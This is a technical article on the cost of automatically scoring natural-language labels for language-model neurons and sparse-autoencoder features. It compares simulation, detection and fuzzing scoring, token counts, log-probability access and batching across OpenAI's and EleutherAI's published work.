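# The cost of scoring automated feature labels at scale, and the choice of scorer model

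## How a feature label is scored and where the cost arises

Automated interpretability is the use of one language model to describe what the internal parts of another do. Researchers turned to it because a modern model has far more parts than people could inspect one at a time. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2 and then score each description against the neuron's behaviour. OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, lists heavy use of computing among the method's limitations. Later projects apply the same idea to millions of units. At a tenth of a cent per score, scoring a million units costs $1,000.

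### Features, dictionaries and labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. A feature is a direction or unit in these activations that is active on some tokens and not on others. The simplest candidates are single neurons, the model's built-in units, but they are hard to describe in a phrase because most are active in several quite different kinds of text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2025) gives this as the reason for studying combinations of neurons instead.

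A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds such combinations. It is a small neural network with an encoder, which turns the activations of one token into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original activations from the few values that are not zero. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, the two parts are

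$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $x$ is the token's list of activations and $z$ is the list of feature values. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ to bring the rebuilt list $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. A feature's activation on a token is its value in $z$, and its direction is its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

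A dictionary is the full set of features that an SAE learns for one place in the model. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, Paulo and colleagues used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 131,000 features per layer.

A label is a short natural-language description of a feature, also called an explanation or an interpretation. In a July 2024 blog post, EleutherAI showed two ways a label can fail, using a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it covers all the places where the feature is active, but low precision, because it also covers places where the feature is inactive, such as "bus stop" and "full stop". The label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is precise but has low recall, because it misses "won't stop".

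### Three steps from text to score

Software first runs the subject model, whose features researchers want to label, over a large body of text and records where each feature is active and how strongly. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, and *Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's guide to the group's software library delphi, recommends at least that many. One pass covers every feature in the dictionary, so the cost per feature is small. But the sample must be large enough to include rare features. In the 131,000-feature dictionaries, on average 30% of the features in a layer were active at most 200 times in the sample, and 15% were never active, so they could not be labeled.

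In the second step an explainer, usually a larger language model, receives some of the contexts on which the feature was active (short pieces of text, often 32 tokens) and writes the label. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer 40 contexts per feature, marked the active tokens, and listed the strength of each activation after the text. Contexts with the strongest activations tend to produce narrow labels. For example, if the strongest activations of the "stop" feature all follow "don't", the label will probably leave out "won't".

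The third step is scoring. A scorer, which may be the same model as the explainer, gets the label and some text but not the recorded activations. It uses the label to make predictions about the text, and software checks them against the recorded activations.

### Five kinds of score

Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring. Paulo and colleagues proposed the other four methods below because simulation was expensive and because a label can fail in ways that simulation misses.

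- In *simulation scoring* the scorer reads the label and a context and returns a predicted activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.
- In *detection scoring* the scorer reads the label and a handful of contexts and returns a yes or no for each whole context. The score is the accuracy of those answers.
- In *fuzzing* the scorer reads the label and contexts with marks around certain tokens, and returns a yes or no on whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. Some of the marks sit on the wrong tokens, and the score is again the accuracy.
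- In *embedding scoring* a small encoder, a model that turns text into a vector, reads the label and each context separately and returns a vector for each. The score measures how reliably the label's vector lies closer to activating contexts than to non-activating ones.
- In *intervention scoring* software changes the feature while the subject model writes, and the scorer reads the resulting text and returns the probability it gives to the label. The score is the average rise in the logarithm of that probability over text from the unchanged model.

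Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes out the two most common measures. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$, $\hat{a}_t$ the predicted one, and a bar marks the mean over all tokens of all contexts, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

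The measure for yes-or-no answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on activating contexts and the accuracy on non-activating contexts. Averaging matters because the two groups are seldom the same size. For example, EleutherAI tested detection on 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts per feature. A scorer that always answered yes would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

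Suppose that half of the activating contexts for the "stop" feature contain "don't stop" and half contain "won't stop". A scorer that follows the narrow label exactly gets half of the activating contexts and all of the non-activating ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. If it follows the broad label, it gets every activating context right and errs only on non-activating contexts that contain "stop". Twenty random snippets of web text may well not contain the word, so the broad label can score close to 1. Fuzzing does not help either, because a mark on "stop" fits the broad label whatever word comes before it.

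To show that the label is too broad, a researcher needs either many more random contexts or contexts chosen because they contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. Gao and colleagues judged that using many more random contexts would be extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. They turned to a cheaper method that describes a feature by word patterns with wildcards, which can't express as much as an English sentence. The delphi library can instead search the text for non-activating contexts that are similar in meaning to the activating ones.

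Tight budgets also affect the choice of activating contexts. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scored each feature on 640 tokens. A random sample of that size would contain strong activations for only the most common features, so they mixed each feature's strongest contexts with random ones. They would have preferred to use only random text if the sample had been large enough. The mixture became standard for simulation, and Paulo and colleagues describe it as a low-compute way to reduce variance that introduces bias.

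### What one feature costs

For one feature and one kind of score, the cost is

$$\text{calls} \times (\text{input tokens} \times \text{input price} + \text{output tokens} \times \text{output price}) + \text{computing time on the subject model}$$

A call is one request to the scorer. Its input tokens are the instructions, worked examples, label and contexts, and its output tokens are the scorer's reply. Providers usually charge several times more per output token than per input token. EleutherAI's detection test put five contexts in each prompt, so the 70 contexts for each feature took 14 calls.

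In detection and fuzzing, input accounts for nearly all of the cost, because the scorer reads a long prompt and answers with a short list of ones and zeros. In simulation, the split depends on how the predictions are obtained. If the scorer writes out a value for every token, output grows with the length of the text and becomes a substantial share of the cost, although input is still larger in the token counts of Paulo and colleagues. If software can take all the predictions from a single pass over the prompt, there is almost no output, and only the input cost remains. Embedding scoring produces no output text, and its input goes to a small, cheap encoder.

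These four scores need the subject model only for the shared pass over the text in the first step. In intervention scoring, the last term of the equation is the largest, because for every feature the subject model has to generate text with and without the intervention, after a search for the right intervention strength. The scorer reads only short passages.

A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Log probabilities let a researcher see how confident the model was in a yes or no without paying for more output, but only some providers return them. Single-pass simulation needs the log probabilities of tokens in the prompt itself, and Paulo and colleagues note that providers of the leading closed models do not give access to those. Cunningham and colleagues simulated with GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 because OpenAI's public interface did not return log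 probabilities for GPT-4.

Batching puts several contexts into one prompt so that they share the instructions, worked examples and label. This reduces the number of calls, and each call grows only by the length of the added contexts. Detection and fuzzing suit batching because each extra context adds only one digit to the answer. However, one badly formed answer can make the results for the whole batch unusable.

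Prompt caching, or prefix caching, reuses the computation for opening text that many prompts share. This text must be identical from the first token, so the fixed instructions and worked examples go first and the label and contexts go last. Providers that support caching generally charge less for the repeated part. Caching and batching both reduce the expense of repeating instructions, so a researcher who already uses large batches saves less from caching.

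### Paying per token or per hour

The equation uses prices per token, which is how commercial providers bill. A researcher can also rent or buy graphics processors (GPUs) and run an open-weight scorer on them. The delphi library supports both approaches: it can send requests to OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, or run the scorer locally with the open-source program vLLM. A machine costs the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, so the cost per feature is the hourly rate divided by the number of features it scores per hour. Batching and caching save money on such a machine only by raising its hourly output. Running the scorer directly also gives the researcher every log probability the model computes.

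Papers often report the cost of running a scorer on local hardware as time rather than money. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open-weight model, as its scorer on a workstation with four GPUs. Evaluating more than 600 SAEs took about 150 to 200 GPU-hours, most of them for automated labelling and scoring. Converting that total to dollars per feature requires an hourly rate and the number of features scored, and the total also includes some other measurements.

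Comparing published costs therefore requires knowing how many contexts each score covers, which model did the scoring, and the date of the prices. Cost rises almost in proportion to the number of contexts. The prices in EleutherAI's 2024 post cover five contexts per feature and those of Paulo and colleagues cover 100, a twentyfold difference before accounting for token prices. The choice of model affects both the price per token and the score. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gave lower scores to the same labels, so a lower published cost may be for a different measurement.

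Dates matter because providers change their prices and retire models, and EleutherAI gives its prices as of July 30, 2024. Few conventions require authors to report such details. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a checklist for papers that report these scores. The checklist covers the text corpus, the number of activating contexts and how they were selected, the number of random draws, the explainer's name and version, and a measure of stability, but not the scorer or the cost.

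## OpenAI's 2023 scoring of GPT-2 XL neurons

Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in work published on May 9, 2023. The subject model was GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each and 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the scorer. OpenAI has not published its size, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024) repeat an estimate of about 1.75 trillion parameters in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. That would make the scorer more than a thousand times larger than the subject model.

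### Scoring texts and results

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and found the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote the neuron's label from those 20 texts, because strongly activating texts gave better labels than random ones.

OpenAI reported two scores, one on random texts alone and one on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Scores are higher on the mixture, partly because it gives more weight to how well the label fits the neuron's strongest activations.

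OpenAI also chose between two measures of a good simulation. Ablation scoring puts the simulated activations into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real ones and measures how far the model's predictions of the next token change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

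Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$. In the numerator, the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace those of neuron $n$. In the denominator, the neuron's mean activation $\mu$ replaces them. AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the tokens of the text. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. The score is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one that does no better than the mean.

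Atkinson and Feucht call this the gold standard, but it always costs more than correlation because, after the same simulation by GPT-4, GPT-2 XL has to process every text again with the altered neuron. OpenAI found that the correlation between simulated and true activations was a reasonable substitute and used it for most of the work.

Most labels scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total, and described most of those as not very interesting. In layer 10, the average score on the mixed texts was 0.147. The layer's average rose to 0.718 when the researchers searched for directions that were easier to describe, instead of using single neurons. The search alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the simulation, so each direction needed several rounds of labelling and simulation.

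OpenAI's announcement gives no cost in dollars or tokens. The researchers had good reason to pay for a large scorer, because a weak simulator can give a good label a low score. They tested simulators of several sizes and found that larger ones predicted better, though none matched human performance.

A high score did not guarantee a good label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether each GPT-2 XL neuron was active on all the text its label described and on no other text. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. The paper also tested whether the neurons had the effect on the model that their labels implied, and found little evidence that they did. Both tests are stricter than measuring correlation on a mixture that includes the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

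OpenAI published the labels and scores together with the simulation results and several samples of activations for each neuron. On August 30, 2023, OpenAI announced that its software had mistakenly computed activations with a slightly different version of GELU, the function that turns a neuron's input into its activation, according to release notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009 and the 99.9th percentile was 0.17. Anyone with the stored simulations can compare them with corrected activations without paying for GPT-4 again, though new labels would need new calls.

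### Simulation with one call per token

OpenAI's released code contains two ways to get a simulated activation from a model's log probabilities. The simpler one makes a separate call for each token of the text.

Both methods use whole numbers from 0 to 10. For the worked examples in the prompt, software rescales each neuron's activations so that the strongest becomes 10 and anything at or below zero becomes 0. Correlation does not depend on units, so the simulator's answers don't need to be converted back to the neuron's own scale.

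To predict the activation on one token, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a prompt with instructions, which include the hint that most activations are 0, and worked examples for other neurons.
2. It adds the label to be scored and the text up to and including the token in question, then repeats that token and asks for its activation.
3. It requests a reply of a single token, along with the log probabilities of the 15 most likely candidates for that reply.
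4. It keeps the candidates that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, turns their log probabilities into probabilities, and rescales these so that they add up to 1.
5. It takes the average of the numbers, weighted by these probabilities.

If $p_t(k)$ is the probability of the number $k$ as the activation on token $t$, the prediction is

$$\hat{a}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)}{\sum_{k=0}^{10} p_t(k)}$$

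This average, called the expected value, contains more information than the single most likely number. Suppose the simulator gives a token's activation a probability of 0.85 of being 0, 0.10 of being 3 and 0.05 of being 6. The most likely number is 0, but the expected value is 0.6, which reflects the 0.15 probability of a nonzero activation. In a text where most tokens have an activation of 0, such small differences affect the correlation.

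The text in the prompt stops at the token in question, so the simulator can't use later words. GPT-2 XL has the same restriction, because a neuron's activation on a token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

The disadvantage is that a 64-token text needs 64 calls, each of which repeats the instructions and worked examples.

### Simulation with one call per text

The second method gets all 64 predictions from one call. The prompt lists the text with one token per line, each followed by a tab and the word "unknown" in place of its activation. The software reads the probabilities that the simulator gave to other words at each "unknown", without the simulator writing any text.

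This works because a language model computes a probability distribution for the next token at every position of its input. The distribution after the token "stop" and its tab is based on the label and the text up to and including "stop", and it can be read even though the prompt continues with "unknown".

The model assigns probability to numbers only because of the worked examples. In each one, the activations begin as "unknown" and change to real numbers partway through. Since the change could come at any line, the model gives some probability to "unknown" and divides the rest among the numbers that would fit.

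Take a neuron with the label "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" and a text that contains "don't stop". On the line for "stop", the simulator might give these probabilities:

| Candidate | Probability | Rescaled without "unknown" | Contribution to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

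The four numbers have a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each number's probability by 0.40. The predicted activation is 3.2 + 2.7 + 1.4 = 7.3. The software repeats this calculation on every line, so a single reply gives predicted activations for the whole text.

This method scores a 64-token text in one call instead of 64. At ten texts per neuron, scoring all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL takes about 3.1 million calls, compared with about 197 million at one call per token.

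The saving in tokens is slightly smaller than the 64-fold saving in requests. Each line of the list takes about four tokens (the word, the tab, "unknown" and the line break), so the list for a 64-token text takes about 256. If the instructions, examples and label take 1,000 tokens, one call per text uses about 1,256 input tokens. One call per token uses 64 × 1,000 tokens for the repeated part and 1 + 2 + … + 64 = 2,080 for the growing text. The total is about 66,000, or 53 times as many. Prompt caching would reduce the price of the repeated part but not the number of requests. EleutherAI later reported token counts and dollar costs for simulation and its alternatives.

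The format also causes a few errors. The simulator may split text into tokens differently from the subject model, and a token that contains a line break can merge with the layout of the list. The simulator then doesn't receive the line as intended, and OpenAI's code enters a prediction of 0.

### Why the method needs log probabilities for the prompt

Many providers return log probabilities only for the tokens that the model writes. That is enough when scoring uses one call per token, because the model replies with the activation. With one call per text, the activations are predicted at positions inside the prompt, so the provider has to return log probabilities for the prompt, including those of candidate tokens that do not appear in it.

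In 2023, a request to OpenAI's text completion interface could set the reply length to zero and ask for the prompt back with log probabilities. OpenAI's code did this and requested 15 candidates per position. In *Possible bug?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that the same kind of request to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, returned different log probabilities for an identical prompt on each call. Two simulations of the same label could therefore differ slightly.

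OpenAI's customers could not make such a request to GPT-4. The April 2023 blog post *just ask for logprobs* suggests a commercial reason, since competitors could use the probabilities for distillation (training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one). The code OpenAI released with its labels therefore ran on models the company offered to the public, and outside researchers could not use it to repeat the GPT-4 simulations.

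### The 640-token protocol of Cunningham and colleagues

Within months, Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the labels for *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but had to use GPT-3.5 for the simulation, which needs log probabilities.

They took a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for a total of 3.2 million tokens. For each feature they found the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and gave five of them to GPT-4 to write a label. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, or 640 tokens in all. They skipped any feature that was active in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments.

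The protocol needs ten simulation calls per feature at one call per text. The main comparison covered 150 features for each method at each layer, so the average score for one method at one layer took 1,500 calls. It would have taken 96,000 with one call per token.

The paper gives no reason for stopping at 640 tokens and reports no cost. A grant of credits from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program paid for the labelling and scoring, so the budget was fixed, and cost may well be why the sample was small.

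Each feature's score is a correlation over only ten fragments, so a few strong activations can determine it. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The averages are more reliable, and they supported the paper's main claim that SAE features are easier to describe than neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the test on random fragments only, the scores fell sharply, as they had for OpenAI, but SAE features still scored above the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers.

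Even the random fragments were not fully random, because the protocol accepted only fragments in which the feature's activation varied. The simulator was therefore never tested on fragments in which a sparse feature stayed inactive throughout, which inflated the scores of labels that were too broad.

### How access changed after 2023

In September 2023 OpenAI introduced gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement for text-davinci-003. Durner, in *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*, noted that it supported log probabilities. According to Willison, in *LLM 0.11*, it returned up to five alternatives per token, a third of the number OpenAI's simulation code requested. If one of the five is "unknown", at most four numbers remain for calculating the expected value. Four numbers are enough for the "stop" example above, but they omit part of the distribution when the simulator spreads its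 probability over many numbers.

A month later, OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for prompt tokens on this model. Only its base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, still returned them, and these were weaker than the GPT-4 simulator of the original study. OpenAI's chat models later began returning log probabilities, but only for the tokens they write. They can therefore be used for simulation with one call per token, but not with the cheaper method.

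OpenAI later labelled its completion models as legacy and planned to remove their test page from the menu on January 14, 2025, according to *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*.

Researchers who wanted a strong closed model as simulator had three ways around the restriction, and all of them cost more or measure less:

- They could ask for the same activation many times and average the answers, a workaround that *just ask for logprobs* mentions for GPT-4. For the "stop" example, the answers have a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the average of 20 answers would still typically be off by about 0.6 on the scale of 10. A text of 64 tokens would need 1,280 answers.
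- They could ask the model to state its probabilities in words, which is the approach that the same post goes on to test. The answer then depends on how well the model can report its own uncertainty.
- They could have the model write out an activation for every token.

OpenAI's code includes a version of the third approach. The prompt lists the tokens with blank activations, and the simulator copies the list and fills in the numbers. This still takes one call per text, but the simulator writes at least four tokens per line, or more than 256 for a 64-token text, all billed at the higher output price.

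The predictions are also coarser, because the simulator gives one whole number per token and the software has no probabilities to average. A token with an expected value of 0.6 would probably get a 0. The simulator also receives the complete text before it writes the first number, so it can use later words that had no influence on the real activation. If it changes, drops or adds a single token when copying the text, the code discards the reply and enters 0 for the entire text, so copying errors can give a good label a poor score.

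OpenAI's January 2025 terms may no longer hold in 2026, and other providers set their own. Simulating with a commercial model therefore requires checking its current documentation for whether log probabilities cover the prompt or only the reply, and how many candidates the API returns per position. A complete reading needs at least twelve candidates, eleven for the values on the scale and one for "unknown".

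## EleutherAI's token counts for detection, fuzzing and simulation

OpenAI reported no token counts for simulation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured them when it proposed detection and fuzzing as cheaper replacements. It published cost figures for five contexts per feature in a July 2024 blog post and for 100 contexts per feature in a 2025 conference paper by Paulo and colleagues. The dollar amounts in both are now old, but readers can recalculate them from the token counts at current prices.

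### The July 2024 figures

For the post, EleutherAI ran each method with Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. The researchers used a quantized copy, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory, and turned on vLLM's prefix caching. They then calculated what the tokens would cost with OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at OpenRouter's rates on July 30, 2024. The table below gives tokens and seconds for one feature and five scoring contexts, and dollars for a million features.

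| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the label | 963 | 30 | 3.1 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing | 778 | 12 | 4.3 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation | 24,075 | 1,598 | 73.9 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

Simulation used 31 times as many input tokens as detection and 133 times as many output tokens. The simulator had to return its predictions in JSON, a structured text format, and extra software forced every reply to be valid. EleutherAI says this is why simulation was so slow. A detection reply for five contexts is a list of five ones and zeros, which takes 12 tokens regardless of the contexts' length.

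At these speeds, one card processing a million features one at a time would need about 50 days for detection and more than two years for simulation. vLLM can process many requests at once, so a well-organised run would be faster.

The dollar columns match, to within about 3%, prices per million tokens of $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output with GPT-4o mini, and $3 and $15 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The cost of scoring a million features is the number of tokens for one feature times the price per million tokens. Detection with Claude uses 778 input tokens and 12 output tokens per feature, so a million features cost 778 × $3 + 12 × $15 = $2,514, compared with $2,540 in the post.

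The published price covers one prompt with five contexts. EleutherAI's tests used 70 contexts per feature for detection and another 70 for fuzzing, which is 14 prompts for each score. At 14 prompts per score, giving each of a million features one score costs about $35,600 with Claude or $1,750 with GPT-4o mini.

Even the count for five contexts may be too low. Of the 778 input tokens, 725 are the same in every prompt and 53 vary. If the contexts were 32 tokens long, as in the later paper, five would take up 160 tokens. The later paper's counts imply 51 varying tokens per context, so the post may have counted one context instead of five. The prompt would then have about 990 tokens, and the Claude price would rise by a quarter to about $3,150.

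### Where the 150-fold saving comes from

The post's headline result is that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Dividing $200,000 by $1,300 gives a saving of about 150 times. But two things changed between those figures, the scoring method and the model:

$$\frac{200{,}000}{1{,}300} = \underbrace{\frac{200{,}000}{8{,}500}}_{\text{method}} \times \underbrace{\frac{8{,}500}{1{,}300}}_{\text{model}} \approx 23.5 \times 6.5 \approx 154$$

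This split assumes the $200,000 is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a model with similar prices. A researcher already using a cheap open-weight model for simulation would get only the first factor of savings by switching to detection.

The first factor is uncertain because the post's table gives a total of about $149,000, not $200,000. At the table's rate, simulating 1.5 million features with Claude costs $144,000, and writing the labels adds about $5,000. Starting from $149,000, the change of method cuts the total cost by a factor of about 17. It cuts the cost of scoring alone by a factor of about 38. The overall saving is smaller because labels cost the same in both pipelines and make up more than half the cost of the cheaper one.

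The $8,500 also covers very little scoring. With Claude, a label and one scoring prompt of five contexts cost $5,940 per million features, or $8,910 for 1.5 million, which is close to the $8,500. If the $1,300 covers the same work, Llama cost about $0.49 per million tokens.

Scoring 1.5 million features with both detection and fuzzing on 70 contexts each, as in the post's experiments, would cost about $17,000 with Llama and $112,000 with Claude. Simulation on 70 contexts with Claude would cost about $2 million. Simulation is therefore still much more expensive than the other two methods, but $1,300 is far too low a budget for scores like those in the post.

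### The 2025 table for 100 contexts

Paulo and colleagues made a more reliable cost estimate by counting tokens for 100 contexts per feature. They also distinguished all-at-once simulation, which is OpenAI's method and uses one call per text, from token-by-token simulation, in which the simulator writes out its predictions. The prices below are for 100,000 features, a tenth of the number in the post's table.

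| Method | Input tokens per feature | Of which repeated | Output tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

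The repeated tokens are the ones a provider could cache, but the prices include no discount for that.

The table gives no date or prices per token, but its rows are enough to work out the prices. All-at-once simulation produces almost no output, so nearly all of its cost is input. For 100,000 features, it uses 10.49 billion input tokens and costs $3,600, or about $0.34 per million. Detection uses 1.7 billion input tokens, which cost $578 at this price. The remaining $10 of detection's cost pays for 24 million output tokens, or about $0.40 per million. The same prices give $676 for fuzzing, exactly as in the table. The Claude column again matches prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

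The post's and the paper's Claude prices agree well when both cover 100 contexts. Scaling up the post's prices from five contexts gives $5,080 per 100,000 features for detection and $192,000 for simulation. The paper's prices are $5,500 and $219,100, or 8% and 14% higher. But its Llama price is about 30% lower than the one implied by the post's headline.

Paulo and colleagues conclude from the table that fuzzing and detection are at least five times cheaper than all-at-once simulation. This is correct for both models, with ratios of 5.3 and 6.1 for Llama and 5.1 and 5.7 for Claude. They also conclude that token-by-token simulation costs 30 times more than fuzzing or detection. The ratios are 28 and 32 with Llama. They are 35 and 40 with Claude, because Claude's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens and only token-by-token simulation produces much output.

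The $31,500 price for all-at-once simulation with Claude is hypothetical, because the method needs prompt log probabilities and closed models do not return them. Simulation with Claude would actually cost $219,100. Paulo and colleagues argue that detection or fuzzing with Llama should be compared with simulation with Claude, since only simulation scores rose noticeably with the more expensive model. On that comparison, simulation costs more than 300 times as much.

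The simulation counts fit one call per context much better than one call per token, which is what "token by token" suggests and what the simpler of OpenAI's two methods uses. With one call per token, 100 contexts of 32 tokens would need 3,200 calls. The 496,900 input tokens would then average 155 per call, too few for the instructions and worked examples. With one call per context, each call would have about 4,500 tokens of repeated instructions and examples, 460 tokens of new text, and a 467-token reply listing every token with its predicted activation. The simulation in the July 2024 post was similar, with 4,815 input tokens and 320 output tokens per context. Simulating 100 contexts with one call per token would cost several times more than the table's highest figure.

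To compare the kinds of score, Paulo and colleagues computed all of them for 800 labels with Llama models and a small encoder. They repeated the simulation with Claude on only 100 features, citing the cost. The comparison used 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts per feature, twice the number in the cost table. At the token-by-token price, simulation with Claude costs about $4.40 per feature, or roughly $440 for 100 features and $3,500 for all 800.

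EleutherAI's main experiments scored each feature on 200 contexts, so the table's prices for detection and fuzzing need doubling to match them. Detection with Llama then costs about 1.2 cents per feature, or about $6 for the 500 or so features on which they tested different ways of writing labels. A complete set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features at each of its 42 layers, has 5.5 million features, and detection for all of them would cost about $65,000.

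### What batching saves

Each detection and fuzzing prompt contained five contexts, according to the paper's appendix. The output count confirms this, since 240 output tokens per feature is 20 replies of 12 tokens, and 20 prompts of five contexts make 100 contexts.

The detection row therefore splits into two parts. The repeated 11,900 tokens are 20 copies of the same 595 tokens of instructions and worked examples. The remaining 5,100 tokens are new text, or 51 for each context. If $N$ is the number of contexts per feature, $b$ the number in each prompt, $S$ the repeated tokens per prompt and $c$ the new tokens per context, the input for one feature is

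$$T(b) = \frac{N}{b}\,S + N c$$

With $N = 100$, $S = 595$ and $c = 51$, scoring takes 64,600 input tokens at one context per prompt, 17,000 at five and about 8,100 at twenty. Going from one to five saves 74% of the tokens, and going to twenty saves 52% of the remainder. Further gains shrink quickly because the total cannot fall below the 5,100 tokens of new text.

The formula is slightly off because the 51 tokens per context include a share of the label, which appears only once in each prompt. If the label takes about 30 tokens, as in the post, the fixed part of each prompt is 625 tokens and each context adds 45. This changes the results by at most about 6%.

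Batching also explains most of detection's advantage over all-at-once simulation. Simulation handles one context per call, and each call repeats about 875 tokens of instructions and examples. Without batching, detection would need 64,600 input tokens and simulation 104,900, or 1.6 times as many. Putting five contexts in each detection prompt reduces detection's input tokens by a factor of 3.8, so simulation uses 6.2 times as many.

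### How batch size affects the scorer's answers

Larger batches are worthwhile only if the scorer's answers stay as good. The delphi library lets users set the number of contexts per prompt, but EleutherAI notes in a code comment that larger numbers make it harder for models to answer in the correct format. Neither the post nor the paper reports scores at different batch sizes. The available evidence comes from other tasks in which a language model judges many short texts, and it is mixed.

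The most encouraging results are for sorting texts into categories. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) describes a test of eight language models on 3,962 expert-labelled tweets, with between 1 and 1,000 tweets per prompt. For most of the models, accuracy stayed stable up to 100 tweets per prompt. The exception was GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, whose accuracy fell steadily from five tweets per prompt onwards. This matters for label scoring because researchers would choose small models to save money.

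*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In more than half of the prompt designs it tested, one text per prompt did not give the most accurate answers. Accuracy fell significantly only at around 1,000 texts per prompt, especially for GPT-4o.

Translation scoring gave much worse results in *BatchGEMBA* (2025), which had models grade translations and compared the grades with human ones. For every model, the correlation fell as the number of translations per prompt rose from one to two and then four. At 16 per prompt, GPT-4o kept only 2% of the quality it had with one. Batching probably hurts detection less, because grading a translation requires finding and classifying its errors, which is harder than giving a yes or no.

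Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. *Judged in Company* (2026) tested the same items in different random batches, on tasks such as judging whether a text is harmful and grading short answers. Changing the batches changed 14.8% of decisions for five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and 10.1% for four models with 14 to 32 billion. Most of the effect came from the items' order and position in the prompt.

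A feature's score averages many answers, so changes in both directions partly cancel out. However, *Judged in Company* found that answers given in batches differ systematically from answers given one at a time. This difference does not cancel out, and taking the majority answer over fifteen different batches did not remove it. Running the batched detection prompts nine times would also take 153,000 input tokens, more than twice as many as putting each context in its own prompt.

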